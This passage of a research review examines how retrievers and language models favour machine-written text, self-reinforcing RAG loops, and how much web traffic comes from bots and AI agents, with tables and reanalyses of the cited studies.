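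Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced this result with four retrievers. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims with documents that bear on them, a retriever called ANCE put the correct machine-written passage first for 24.7% of queries and the correct human passage first for 15.3%. Let H be the score for human passages and L the score for machine-written ones. The bias is then

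Relative Δ = (H − L) / ½(H + L) × 100%

which gives −9.4 / 20.0, or −47%, for ANCE. A negative value means that machine-written passages rank higher. (The paper prints the formula without the ½, but its figures include it.)

All four of those retrievers had gone through training on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries matched with relevant passages. Xion and Nejdl therefore took models that had only had a first stage of training, without such labeled examples, and trained them further on different data. They tested them on SciFact and on NQ320K, a much larger set of general questions. Two of their four models gave these values of Relative Δ for the top result:

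| Further training | Contriever, SciFact | Contriever, NQ320K | E5, SciFact | E5, NQ320K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +19.9% | +17.7% | −117.2% | +51.0% |
| MS MARCO | −25.5% | −22.6% | −37.7% | −17.2% |
| Human passages from the test's own dataset | −16.5% | +96.4% | −10.0% | +43.7% |
| Machine rewrites of the same passages | −57.1% | −49.7% | −16.7% | −5.7% |

SciFact has only 300 test queries, so values within about 30 points of zero could easily be due to chance. NQ320K has 7,830, and the reversals are clear there. Without further training, Contriever ranks human passages higher. Training on MS MARCO reverses this tendency, while training on human passages from NQ320K makes it much stronger.

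Xion and Nejdl write that training on MS MARCO consistently shifts rankings toward machine-written text, but their tables support a weaker claim. After this training, seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset favored machine-written passages at the top rank. However, three of the eight had favored them even more strongly before, so training moved those three toward human text. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that dense retrievers have a built-in bias toward machine writing.

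The leading explanation for the bias was perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is. Wang and colleagues had proposed that retrievers treat predictable text as more relevant, and machine-written text is usually more predictable. To test this, Xion and Nejdl attached a word-prediction component to each retriever to measure each passage's predictability to the retriever itself. They then counted how often the more predictable passage of a pair also got the higher relevance score. If perplexity drove the bias, the rate should be well above 50%. It stayed near or below that level, and was 42.2% for Contriever on SciFact. However, the added component was trained for a different version of the network and may measure predictability poorly after further training. Such noise would also push the rate toward 50%.

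It is still unclear why a collection like MS MARCO would teach a retriever to rank machine rewrites higher. For a search company, k for the retrieval step depends on the training data it chooses. Model-written passages are a poor choice if the company wants to avoid source bias, since training on them led to a preference for machine-written text in seven of eight cases.

### A pool that is two-thirds machine-written

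In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) tested what happens as the machine-written share of available documents grows. The researchers, from the South Korean search company NAVER, took 1,000 queries from MS MARCO and collected ten web pages for each through Google. Then they had a small model, GPT-5-nano, write 20 more documents per query. Each combined a random selection of the original pages and used their most distinctive keywords, as a content farm might to attract search traffic.

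They added these documents one at a time, so the machine-written share of the pool rose from zero to 20 out of 30. At each stage they recorded the machine-written share of the top ten results, the share of the documents that the answering model cited, and how often its answer was correct:

| Pool | Top ten (BM25) | Cited (BM25) | Correct answers (BM25) | Top ten (LLM ranker) | Cited (LLM ranker) | Correct answers (LLM ranker) |
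|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 0% | 0% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 42.9% | 56.1% | 69.5% | 45.1% | 52.7% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68.1% | 76.8% | 69.1% | 76.0% | 78.5% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81.0% | 87.0% | 67.7% | 80.0% | 81.7% | 70.2% |

In the last row, about 8 of the 20 machine-written documents reached the top ten, compared with 2 of the 10 originals. A machine-written document was therefore roughly twice as likely to reach the top ten (k = 2). With BM25, machine-like style can't explain the difference, because BM25 only scores matching words. More likely reasons are the keywords and the combining of several sources into one document.

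The steady accuracy is less reassuring than it looks, because the machine-written documents were better evidence on average than the originals they replaced. A judging model found the correct answer in 66.8% of the machine-written documents and 51.7% of the originals, presumably because each new document drew on several old ones. Yet the answering model's answers barely improved. Real machine-written pages may be less accurate than these documents, and Yu and colleagues point out that measuring accuracy alone would hide the loss of variety among the sources.

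In a second condition, the added documents contained deliberate factual errors. With the pool again two-thirds machine-written, these documents filled 19% of the top ten under BM25 and less than 0.1% under the LLM ranker. The answering model cited almost none of them, but the share of correct answers under BM25 still fell from 68.2% to 65.6%. For BM25, k was about 0.12, compared with 2 in the first condition. The researchers generated these documents without using the original pages, so the documents would probably have matched the queries less well even without the errors.

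An auditor who relies on citations can misjudge how much machine-written text a model receives. In the first condition, machine-written text made up a larger share of the cited documents than of the top ten results. In the second, it made up a fifth of what BM25 passed to the model but almost none of what the model cited.

### Exposure compared with the stock share

The closest available comparisons between search results and the wider web are these:

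| What a search system returned | Share | Nearest comparison | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages cited by four chatbots | 16%, or about 23% corrected | English pages with substantial text, start of 2026 | About 27% |
| Sites in Bing's how-to results, 2025 | 13.6% | Common Crawl sites, 2020–2026 | 7.3% |
| Articles in Google's results, June 2025 | 14% | New articles, early 2025 | About 50% |
| Pages cited by ChatGPT, June 2026 | 42.7% | New articles, early 2026 | About 50% |

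The 27% comes from the growth rates that Visokay and colleagues estimate for English-only pages. The figures for new articles are Graphite's.

In both comparisons with new articles, machine-written text makes up a smaller share of search results than of newly published articles. Search results include many articles from before ChatGPT, which would lower the share even if ranking ignored authorship, so the lower share doesn't mean that search engines filter out machine-written text.

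Exposure can be above or below the stock share, depending on the type of question. For questions about health, politics and the environment, the corrected share is 23%, slightly below the 27% for substantial English pages, which implies a k of about 0.8 for the whole path from web to citation. For entity questions in June 2026, ChatGPT's share was 45.8%, while the stock share was around 31%, which implies a k of about 1.9. A model probably reads more machine-written text than the web average when it helps someone shop, and about the average or somewhat less when it looks up a medical or political question.

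The second half of that judgment is less certain because it depends on the choice of baseline. If the right baseline is the 10% that Bestvater and colleagues found for all English pages, even the uncorrected 16% is well above it, and k is about 1.7. The higher baseline from Visokay and colleagues seems more appropriate, because both their study and the citation audit removed menus and footers before running the detector. But their study used a different version of Pangram and left out short pages, which the audit included.

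The same detector and rules were applied to Bing's results and the Common Crawl sample, and the share of machine-written sites was nearly twice as high in Bing's results. This difference is one that He and Govindan attribute to timing, because all their searches took place in 2025, while the Common Crawl sample goes back to 2020 and includes years with almost no machine-written sites. Among sites that first appeared in the first half of 2025, the share was 25.0%. Bing's 13.6% lies between that figure and the overall Common Crawl share, as expected for a mixture of old and new sites, whether or not the ranking favors either kind of writing.

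The companies that run these systems could measure k directly, because they have both the index and a record of what each search placed in the model's context. They would only need to run the same detector on a few thousand pages from each.

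## What changes when a model reads machine-written text?

Experiments have found that machine-written text can affect a model even when its weights are fixed. The text can sway the model's choice between two products or two job applicants, and the model may favor it over a human-written source that gives a different answer. If a model's own answers come back to it as web pages, its later answers can also become more alike. But the most likely cause of these effects is often something other than who wrote the text.

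### Choosing between two descriptions

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether models favor items that a model has described. They collected 109 product listings from an online shop, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 plot summaries of films. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B then wrote rival descriptions. For products, GPT-4 first reduced each human listing to a plain list of features, and the writing model worked from that list and the title. For papers, the writing model received the full text without the abstract, and for films, only the title and year.

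The same five models also acted as selectors. A selector saw a human description and a machine description of the same item, as if they were two different items, and had to recommend one. The researchers asked twice, swapping the order. They also had 13 research assistants, six for each dataset, make the same choices for texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without knowing who had written what. This table gives the share of choices that went to the machine-described item:

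| | GPT-4's text, models choosing | GPT-4's text, people choosing | GPT-3.5's text, models choosing | GPT-3.5's text, people choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

Laurito and colleagues measure bias as how much more often models than people choose items described by a machine. With GPT-4's texts, the difference is 53 percentage points for products, 17 for papers and 12 for films. With GPT-3.5's film summaries, they find no bias.

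The human baseline is weak because one assistant with unusual taste could noticeably change a figure. The assistants could also answer that they had no preference. Laurito, Davis and colleagues counted those answers in the total in their 2024 preprint, *AI AI Bias*, so GPT-4's abstracts got 167 of 279 human answers, or 60%. Without the 24 undecided answers, the share would be 65%. If the published figures follow the same rule, the gap for papers is closer to 12 points than to 17. The gap for products is too large for this to matter much.

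Many of the models also tended to pick whichever item came first. GPT-4 did so in 73% of film comparisons and Llama in 73% of product comparisons. Swapping the order keeps this tendency from favoring either side, but it pulls the result toward 50%. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a model that takes the first item 80% of the time and otherwise picks the machine-described one in 90% of cases. Its measured preference is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 58%, well below the 90% it shows when position doesn't decide. The shares in the table may therefore understate the models' preference for machine-described items.

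### Style, length and quality

In a letter to the journal, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) questioned whether the result has anything to do with AI identity. None of the descriptions were labeled, so the models may simply be responding to style. Yu also suggested that the human texts, especially amateur ones, might have been less polished.

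In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered that experts typically write product listings and abstracts, since online sellers often hire professionals and academics write their abstracts carefully. Wikipedia's volunteer editors wrote the film summaries. Kulveit and colleagues had included human judges to catch differences in quality. They accept that style may be the cause, but argue that a model would still be making a mistake if it treated prose style as evidence of a better product. The harm to people who write their own listings would also be the same.

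For products, the reply seems right about quality. People mostly preferred the human-written listings, so a visible lack of polish in those listings can't explain why the models preferred the machine-written ones. For papers, people also leaned toward GPT-4's abstracts, so better writing could account for much of the models' preference.

Length doesn't explain the result for papers, because the researchers told the models to match the length of the human abstracts. Without that instruction, the machine versions were two to three times as long. The article describes no similar instruction for products or films, so length may have contributed to those results.

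Sales language explains little of the preference for GPT-4's listings. The preprint tested a second prompt that left out the title and no longer asked for an attractive description. On average, the eight selectors still chose GPT-4's version 83% of the time, while their rate of choosing GPT-3.5's version fell from 66.5% to 61%. Films are a weaker test of style than products, because a model that writes a plot summary from memory may include different facts as well as different wording.

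### Machine text in general or a model's own

A model might favor machine-written text in general or its own text in particular. If each model favored its own text, a seller would need a separate listing for each shopping assistant.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used the original study's public data to separate the two. Each dataset gives a grid of 25 cells, one for each pairing of a writing model *i* with a selector *j*. The share of choices that went to the machine text is then

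y(i, j) = μ + a(i) + b(j) + γ · [i = j] + e(i, j)

Here μ is the overall level, a(i) is how appealing model *i*'s writing is to all selectors, and b(j) is how much selector *j* favors machine text in general. The term [i = j] is 1 when a model judges its own writing and 0 otherwise, and e is noise. The own-model premium, γ, equals the average of the five diagonal cells minus the average of the other twenty.

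| Dataset | Own text | Other models' text | Premium | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% | +1.3 points | −2.6 to 5.3 |
| Papers | 60.5% | 61.5% | −1.0 points | −4.6 to 2.7 |
| Films | 67.4% | 62.0% | +5.4 points | −1.3 to 12.1 |
| All three | | | +1.9 points | −0.8 to 4.6 |

To check the pooled figure against chance, Żatuchin reassigned which selector counted as each writer's "self" in all 120 possible ways. In 17 of these assignments, the premium was at least as large as the observed one. The test would have detected a true premium of 5 points 97% of the time, so a premium that large is unlikely, but the test could easily have missed one of 2 or 3 points.

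The shared preference is far larger. All five selectors chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, so a seller could use one machine-friendly listing for all of them.

Films might be an exception. They have the largest premium of the three datasets, and they are the only one for which the models wrote from memory. A selector may have favored its own summary because the summary matched what the model had learned about the film in training. But the interval includes zero, so there may be no real premium.

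Position bias could hide a model's preference for its own text. Llama chose by position in 72% of the comparisons that involved its own product descriptions, compared with 26% of those that involved other models' descriptions. In the raw data, it therefore appears to favor its own text about 20 points less. The gap disappeared when Żatuchin kept only the items on which a selector made the same choice in both orders.

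Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and so has a commercial interest in the question. But the counts are public, and all 75 rebuilt cells match the published figures.

### Hiring and grading

Employers use models to screen resumes that applicants may have written with a model. Xu, Li and Jiang studied whether a screening model favors its own writing in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025). Feedbagel's summary of the February 2026 version, *Study Finds AI Hiring Tools Favor AI-Generated Resumes Over Human-Written Ones*, reports a self-preference of 67% to 82% across major commercial and open models. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants. The researchers revised the paper again in June 2026, so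 the figures may have changed.

Comparing resumes a model wrote with human-written ones can't separate self-preference from a general preference for machine text. If screening models share that general preference, as they did for products, an applicant would gain nearly as much from using any good model as from using the employer's. The study also compared each model's resumes with those of other models, which is the better test. According to Żatuchin, the self-preference it found varied a good deal from model to model.

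Developers also use models to grade other models' answers. Self-preference has been studied more in this setting, and Żatuchin reviews that research. Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 20 grading models pairs of equally good answers. Eight favored their own answers and nine favored the other model's. When Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewrote both answers in the same style, self-preference dropped by a third to a half. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that on tasks with checkable answers, strong models mostly favored their own answers because those answers were correct.

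There is stronger evidence that models favor related models. Awuni and colleagues (2026) did not let any model grade its own output, and still found that graders raised the scores of models from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. This could matter in hiring too, since an employer and an applicant may well use different versions of the same product.

Żatuchin's review lists no repeat of the product experiment with models released after 2024. The nearest evidence from a newer model is a citation experiment by Druck and Smith, in which GPT-5.2 Chat cited 9.4% of the machine-written web pages in its context and 7.4% of the human-written ones. The difference disappeared after they adjusted for page quality. Newer models may have lost the general preference, or the results may differ because choosing a source is a different task from choosing a product.

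### Answers from conflicting passages

The passages a model retrieves to answer a question may disagree. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, gave models one passage from Wikipedia and one that a model had written in response to the question. They selected questions for which exactly one passage led to the right answer. On a set of real Google queries, GPT-4 answered 91% of the questions correctly when that passage was the machine-written one and 18% when it was the Wikipedia one. Across four models and two sets of questions, accuracy never exceeded 22.2% when only the Wikipedia passage led to the right answer.

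The models had good reason to favor the machine-written passage, because it was correct more often. For GPT-4, it was correct in 1,120 of the 1,883 conflicts. Always following it would have given 59% correct answers, and GPT-4 scored about 61%. The low scores therefore show that GPT-4 could hardly tell which passage was right and followed the machine-written one nearly every time.

Tan and colleagues found two likelier causes of this preference than length, which they kept nearly equal between the two passages. The machine-written passages were more similar to the question, and the preference was stronger where the difference in similarity was larger. The Wikipedia passages were also fragments of about 100 words, which could begin or end mid-thought.

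Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, removed most of these differences. They had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 paraphrase human passages, then inserted either the true answer or a plausible false one into each version. A model then answered the question from two passages, and its answer revealed which one it had used. The table gives the share of questions on which it used the true passage:

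| Model and source of questions | Human passage true, own passage false | Own passage true, human passage false |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Google queries | 70.3% | 70.9% |
| Llama 2, Google queries | 81.4% | 81.0% |
| GPT-3.5, MS MARCO | 68.7% | 69.3% |
| Llama 2, MS MARCO | 67.3% | 68.0% |

The two columns are almost identical, so authorship made practically no difference to the answers. If the models had favored their own writing, the right-hand column would be clearly higher. Position mattered more, with GPT-3.5 using the passage that came first in 64% to 69% of cases.

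The paper's title is a little too broad, however. Chen and colleagues also had the models rate how suitable each passage was for answering the question, as a ranking program might. GPT-3.5 rated its own paraphrases about the same as the human originals. Llama 2 rated its own 0.56 points out of 5 higher on the Google queries, more than double its preference when asked about general quality.

The preference also reappeared when a model wrote the passages directly from the question and its answer. GPT-3.5 chose these over the human passages in 86% of cases on Google queries and 75% on MS MARCO, while Llama 2 chose them in 38% and 57%, respectively. These tests used just 100 passages.

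The two studies are fairly easy to reconcile because Tan and colleagues used machine text written to answer the question, while Chen and colleagues mostly used machine text that repeated what a person had written. The preference for generated passages remains after controlling for length, but in the answering test it disappears when both passages have the same content. A later study by Ross and colleagues (2026, cited by Żatuchin) also fits this explanation, since readers did best with whichever version of a document kept the answer, regardless of which family of models had rewritten it.

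On the web, this distinction may offer little protection because companies publish many pages written to match particular questions. In the NAVER experiment, the answering model over-cited machine-written documents of this kind. A person could write pages that match questions equally well, but couldn't write as many of them.

Some evidence suggests that the models in Tan and colleagues' experiment favored their own passages over those of other models. Żatuchin applied the same calculation to their results and found a premium equivalent to about 7 percentage points, with a similar premium for passages from models of the same family. The result has a p-value of 1/24, the lowest the test can produce with four models. Żatuchin suggests that a passage a model writes from memory repeats information the model already holds. Tan and colleagues doubt that this explains the general preference for machine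 text, since that preference persisted when the generated passage contradicted the model's own first answer. The repetition could still explain the extra preference for a model's own passages.

### When a model's answers come back as sources

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the best video games and publishes an article based on the reply. The chatbot may find that article the next time somebody asks. Druck and Smith simulated this loop for 1,019 questions, using GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They call the result RAG collapse, after retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering from retrieved text.

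They started with pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for each question in January 2026. In every round, the model answered the question ten times from the sources in its context. It then expanded one or more of the answers into articles without changing the substance. The simulation had three variants:

- **Replace All.** Articles based on the model's answers replace every source after each round, for 10 rounds.
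- **Replace One.** One new article replaces one source in each round, for 20 rounds.
- **Search.** One new article joins a pool that still contains the original pages, and a search tool picks the ten best-matching excerpts from the pool, for up to 30 rounds.

For questions that compare named things, the researchers counted the answers as collapsed when all ten in a round named the same things. For more general questions, GPT-5.2 had to judge every pair in a sample of ten pairs to be paraphrases. These are some of the results:

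| Simulation | Type of question | Collapsed at start | Collapsed at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All, GPT-5.2 Chat | Entity | 3% | 88% |
| Replace One, GPT-5.2 Chat | Entity | 3% | 88% |
| Search, GPT-5.2 Chat | Entity | 2% | 77% |
| Search, GPT-5.2 Chat | Editorial | 32% | 75% |
| Search, GPT-5.2 | Entity | 7% | 74% |
| Replace One, Gemini 3 Pro | Entity | 3% | 80% |
| Replace One, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Entity | 2% | 92% |

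Of 1,528 runs, 1,216 (79.6%) ended in collapse. About 8% had already met the definition of collapse in the first round, before the model saw any of its own articles. In one of the larger Search experiments, the share of answer pairs that were paraphrases of each other rose from 22% to 89%. When the researchers ran the loop without adding self-authored articles, as a control, the answers varied as much as random sampling would predict and no collapse occurred.

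Part of the collapse came very early. In the Replace One variant, a single article made up 10% to 20% of the sources in the second round, and the share of entity questions that collapsed rose from 3% to 23%. Replacing every source raised that share only to 29%.

Chance also affects which answers survive. Nine runs of a question about the best Twitch streamers ended with different lists. In a run about the best video games of all time, *Half-Life* appeared in all ten answers at the start and in none by the tenth round. An item that every answer mentioned at first still had a 7% to 10% chance of disappearing.

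### Why the model relied on its own articles

Druck and Smith looked at the second round of Replace One, where original pages compete for citations with an article the model wrote itself. GPT-5.2 Chat cited its own articles 38.9% of the time, about four times the rate for other machine-written pages, so machine authorship in general can't explain the difference.

Quality explains at most part of why GPT-5.2 cited self-authored articles more often than the originals. The model scored every source on eight qualities, such as accuracy, organization and how directly it answers the question, and self-authored articles scored higher on most of them. But among sources with top marks for directness, organization and relevance, GPT-5.2 still cited 38.2% of the self-authored articles and 13.3% of the originals. In a regression that adjusted for all eight scores, self-authorship added 26 percentage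 points to the citation rate (95% interval 23 to 29).

Length is also unlikely to explain the large effect of self-authored articles, because the researchers had adjusted the prompts until the articles were, on average, about as long as the original pages. The effect therefore remains after the available controls for quality and length.

It is less clear that authorship itself is the cause. A self-authored article also differs from the original pages because it states the answer the model would probably give again and combines what the model found in all the sources. An original page might cover only two of the ten games the model wants to mention. Druck and Smith found that cutting the articles into smaller pieces reduced collapse, which fits the idea that a complete answer in one place has an advantage.

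They write that they can't tell whether the model prefers the content or the style, and propose testing whether one model over-cites another's articles. Having a person write an article from the same ten sources would also help. If the model cited that article as often as its own, it would be favoring a convenient summary rather than its own prose. This seems the likelier outcome, because the product experiments found no extra preference for a model's own output anywhere near 26 points.

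### What the simulations leave out

Replace All and Replace One guarantee that the model reads its own articles. In Search, those articles face only mild competition, because the pool can start with as few as five original pages and grow by up to about 30 articles, all written to answer the exact question. Real search engines choose among far more pages and may filter out near-duplicates or pages from unknown sites.

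Nobody knows, either, how many real pages come from a model's answer to the same question that later retrieves them. Nearly 40% of the original sources in the Replace One test were already machine-written, yet only 3% of entity questions started out collapsed. So ordinary machine-written pages didn't make the answers nearly identical. These pages might still have made the answers less varied, but the test had no sources from before ChatGPT to check this against.

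The simulations also assume that people publish nothing new on the question. A simple model of copying shows how much this could matter. Suppose that each round has N articles and that each recommends one item. With probability m, a person writes the article independently and picks something that no other article recommends. Otherwise, the article copies the pick of a random article from the previous round. Let F be the long-run chance that two articles from the same round agree. Both must be copies, and they must have copied either the same article or two articles that agreed:

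F = (1 − m)² · [1/N + (1 − 1/N) · F]

Without new human articles, F is 1 and all the articles end up the same. When each round has ten articles and people write 10% of them on average, F settles at 0.3, so a fairly small supply of independent writing is enough to prevent full collapse.

That supply has less effect if the model gives extra weight to its own articles. The citation rates of 38.2% and 13.3% suggest a weight of about 2.9 to 1. A human share of 10% then has the effect of a 3.7% share, and F rises to 56%. If people wrote half of the new articles, F would be 3% with equal weights and 11% with the extra weight. These figures understate agreement in practice, because people often recommend the same popular items and may have asked a chatbot first.

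## How often do websites and models deal with AI agents instead of people?

Besides reading more machine-written text, a deployed model may deal with AI agents instead of people. Most published figures count automated requests to websites. Bots make between a third and nearly three-fifths of all website requests, depending on what one counts, but agents working for a user make only a small part of the bot requests. These counts also can't show how often one model answers another.

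### What the 57.5% figure counts

On June 3, 2026, Cloudflare chief executive Matthew Prince posted that bot traffic had passed human traffic "for the first time in the Internet's history" (quoted in Seoteric). He had expected this in 2027. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) puts the bot share at 57.5% of requests for web pages. The share varies widely from day to day, and *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet* (Thubron) reports about 56% at the time of writing and up to 62% during the previous week.

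When someone opens a web page, the browser first requests an HTML file, which holds the page's text and structure, and then requests images, scripts and other files. Cloudflare's chart covers only requests for HTML, according to the definition Affiverse quotes. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) reports that bots made only 34.8% of all requests in June 2026, using data from Cloudflare's public statistics site, Cloudflare Radar.

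The two figures are consistent if bots request fewer images and scripts than people do. Let b and h be the numbers of HTML requests from bots and people, and let m(b) and m(h) be the total number of requests that go with each of them. In all traffic, the ratio of bot requests to human requests is then

(b / h) · (m(b) / m(h))

Bots make 57.5% of requests for HTML and people make 42.5%, a ratio of 1.35. Across all traffic, bots make 34.8% of requests and people make 65.2%, a ratio of 0.53. So a page opened by a person generates about 2.5 times as many requests as a page fetched by a bot.

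The flyingpenguin blog post *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump* objects that Prince presented the HTML figure as a fact about the whole internet. His wording was too broad, but HTML requests are a reasonable measure for anyone interested in pages, since the number of other requests depends largely on how many images and scripts a page contains.

Neither figure measures people, visits or time spent online. SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026) compares a person who looks at four or five sites before buying shoes with a chatbot that might search thousands for the same task. Even a much smaller gap has a large effect. Suppose 90 shoppers open five pages each and another 10 have assistants that open 60 pages each. The assistants make 600 of the 1,050 requests, or 57%, although only 10 of the 100 shoppers used one.

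To recognize bots, Cloudflare gives requests a score from 1 to 99. According to Cloudflare's *Bot classes*, Radar treats scores below 30 as likely automated and the rest as likely human. Text detectors work in a similar way and have similar problems. An agent that works through an ordinary browser can pass as a person, and the software can mistake people for bots. Osmonbekov cites a University of Bamberg study that found detection systems misfired on real traffic and partly blocked 7% to 15% of it.

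A change to the classifier can also look like a change in traffic. TechnologyChecker noticed that the bot share of all requests jumped by about two points on September 24, 2026, in the United States, Germany and Singapore. A new way of classifying requests seems a more likely cause than a sudden change in behavior in three unrelated countries on the same day. The most recent monthly figure, 39.3% for October (Elbeyoglu, 2026, *AI Bot Traffic by Country*), comes after this jump, so it probably overstates the growth since summer.

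### Bots were already ahead in 2025

Cloudflare's own annual review for 2025 contradicts the claim that bots passed people for the first time in 2026. Cloudflare (2025) divided HTML requests into those from people, AI bots, Googlebot (Google's main crawler, which collects pages for both search and AI training), and all other bots. At the start of 2025, the other bots alone made half of the requests, seven points more than people. Their lead reached 25 points in early June. Since the two shares can't total more than 100%, people made at most 37.5% of requests at that point.

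The yearly averages reported by PPC Land are 43.5% for people, 47.9% for other bots, 4.5% for Googlebot and 4.2% for AI bots. Adding up the bots gives this comparison:

| HTML requests on Cloudflare's network | People | All bots |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 43% | 57% |
| Early June 2025 | At most 37.5% | At least 62.5% |
| Average for 2025 | 43.5% | 56.5% |
| December 2, 2025 | 47% | 53% |
| Early June 2026 | 42.5% | 57.5% |

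The bot share in June 2026 was therefore about a point above the 2025 average and at least five points below its level a year earlier. Seoteric dates the crossover to around April 27, 2026. If people were ahead just before that date, they must have overtaken bots sometime after early December, before bots overtook them again. The review and the live chart may also classify some requests differently, so small differences between them may mean little.

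Other sources put the crossover even earlier. SiliconANGLE notes that ordinary bots, such as search crawlers and performance monitors, overtook people more than a decade ago. The security company Thales dates the change to 2023, according to Osmonbekov. Thales puts bots' share of traffic in 2025 at 53%, and Business News This Week's *Are AI Bots Visiting Your Website More Than Humans* reports that malicious bots made 40% of all traffic. Thales bases its percentages on traffic detected by its own research and security systems, so they aren't directly comparable with Cloudflare's.

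### What the bots are doing

Most bots on Cloudflare's network in 2025 had no declared connection to AI. The averages above imply that AI bots made about 7% of bot requests for pages, or 15% with Googlebot included. The AI share has probably grown since. *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026) reports that figure from another company, 51Degrees, and a rise of more than 60% in visits from AI harvesting bots over 12 months.

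AI training crawlers collect text for future models. AI search crawlers build an index that an assistant can consult later. Other AI bots fetch a page when a user asks a question, and agents also click links, fill in forms or buy things.

HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) uses three of these categories for the traffic the company saw on its customers' sites. It calls systems that fetch current information for AI products "scrapers":

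| Share of AI-driven traffic | January 2025 | December 2025 | All of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training crawlers | About 90% | 74% | 67.5% |
| AI scrapers | About 10% | 24% | 31.9% |
| Agents and agentic browsers | Close to 0% | 1.7% | 0.6% (by subtraction) |

The share of training crawlers for the whole year was lower than in either January or December, so it must have dipped in between. Scraper traffic peaked in October at 12 times its January level.

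The "training" category is probably too broad. HUMAN Security also lists each bot's share of AI-driven traffic, and the bots can be sorted so that their shares almost exactly match the three categories. ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages to answer people's questions, made 31.8% of the traffic, nearly the same as the whole scraper category. The Comet browser and ChatGPT Agent together made 0.6%, which matches the agent category. The remaining bots, which would make up the training category, made about 67.5%, but this includes 19.5% from OpenAI's search indexer. The three large bots that mainly collect training data (GPTBot, ClaudeBot and Meta-ExternalAgent) made only about 45%.

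Cloudflare's breakdown of crawler requests by purpose has also shifted. In a post on the company's blog, *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear attribute 52% of requests in June 2026 to training and over 36% to mixed-use crawlers such as Googlebot. For October, Elbeyoglu reports 43.6% for training, 39.3% for mixed purposes, 11.6% for search and 3.9% for fetches on behalf of a user. Changes in labeling may explain part of the drop in training. TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) found that Cloudflare had relabeled this series twice in three months, and that the search share for August halved from one download to the next.

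The mix also depends heavily on the site. The trade publication Search Engine Journal counted 11,100 requests a day to its own servers from ChatGPT-User and 790 from GPTBot (*Complete Crawler List For AI User-Agents (Nov 2026)*, 2026). A news site about search marketing may well attract more questions from chatbot users than most sites do.

### Did agents cause the crossover?

Prince's post attributed the crossover to fast-growing agentic traffic. Weiss and colleagues also wrote that "agent traffic" had crossed a historic threshold, but they gave a threshold for all non-human traffic. Web engineers add to the confusion by using "user agent" for any program that requests a page, including an ordinary browser.

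Prince may have meant "agent" in a broad sense. HUMAN Security reserves the word for systems that navigate sites and complete tasks, while SiliconANGLE takes Prince to mean any system that searches the web because someone asked a chatbot a question. Under either definition, one can work out how large agent traffic would have to be for its removal to bring bots down to half of all page requests. If x is the agents' share of bot requests, then

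57.5 · (1 − x) = 42.5, and so x = 0.26

Agents would need to make about 26% of all bot requests for pages. The available figures use different bases, so they need some conversion:

| What was measured | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Agents and agentic browsers, HUMAN Security, December 2025 | 1.7% | AI-driven traffic |
| Fetches for users, Cloudflare, October 2026 | 3.9% | AI-bot requests |
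| ChatGPT-User, HUMAN Security, 2025 | 31.8% | AI-driven traffic |
| Claude-User, Cloudflare, June 2026 | 10.8% | Requests from bots whose identity Cloudflare has verified |

ChatGPT-User's 31.8% is above the threshold, but it is a share of AI-driven traffic only. AI bots made about 7% of all bot requests for pages on Cloudflare's network in 2025, so ChatGPT-User would account for around 2% of that total. Using 51Degrees' much higher figure for the AI share, it would account for around 7%. Both estimates are far below 26%, though each combines data from two companies with different customers.

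Agents could still have caused much of the increase without being a large part of the total. The best candidate in the data is Claude-User, which fetches pages for users of Anthropic's Claude. According to TechnologyChecker, its share of verified-bot requests rose from below 3.11% in May to 10.78% in June. Even if Cloudflare had verified every bot, Claude-User would have made at most 3.8% of all requests in June, while the bot share has risen 5.2 points since January. TechnologyChecker thinks the jump happened because Cloudflare began to verify Claude-User in June. Whatever the reason, Prince posted on June 3, and Claude-User made at most 1% of all requests in May.

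Data from 2025 also suggest that user-triggered fetching was too small to determine the balance between human and bot traffic. Cloudflare found that such fetching grew more than 15-fold that year. Over the same period, people's share of HTML requests rose from 43% to 47% because other bots' share fell.

Cloudflare may be counting many AI agents as ordinary bots, because it can recognize that an agent is automated without knowing that it uses AI. These agents could have helped bots overtake people. Agents that Cloudflare mistakes for people can't explain the crossover, because they lower the measured bot share. Current evidence supports the claim that agent traffic is growing very fast, but not that it put bots ahead.

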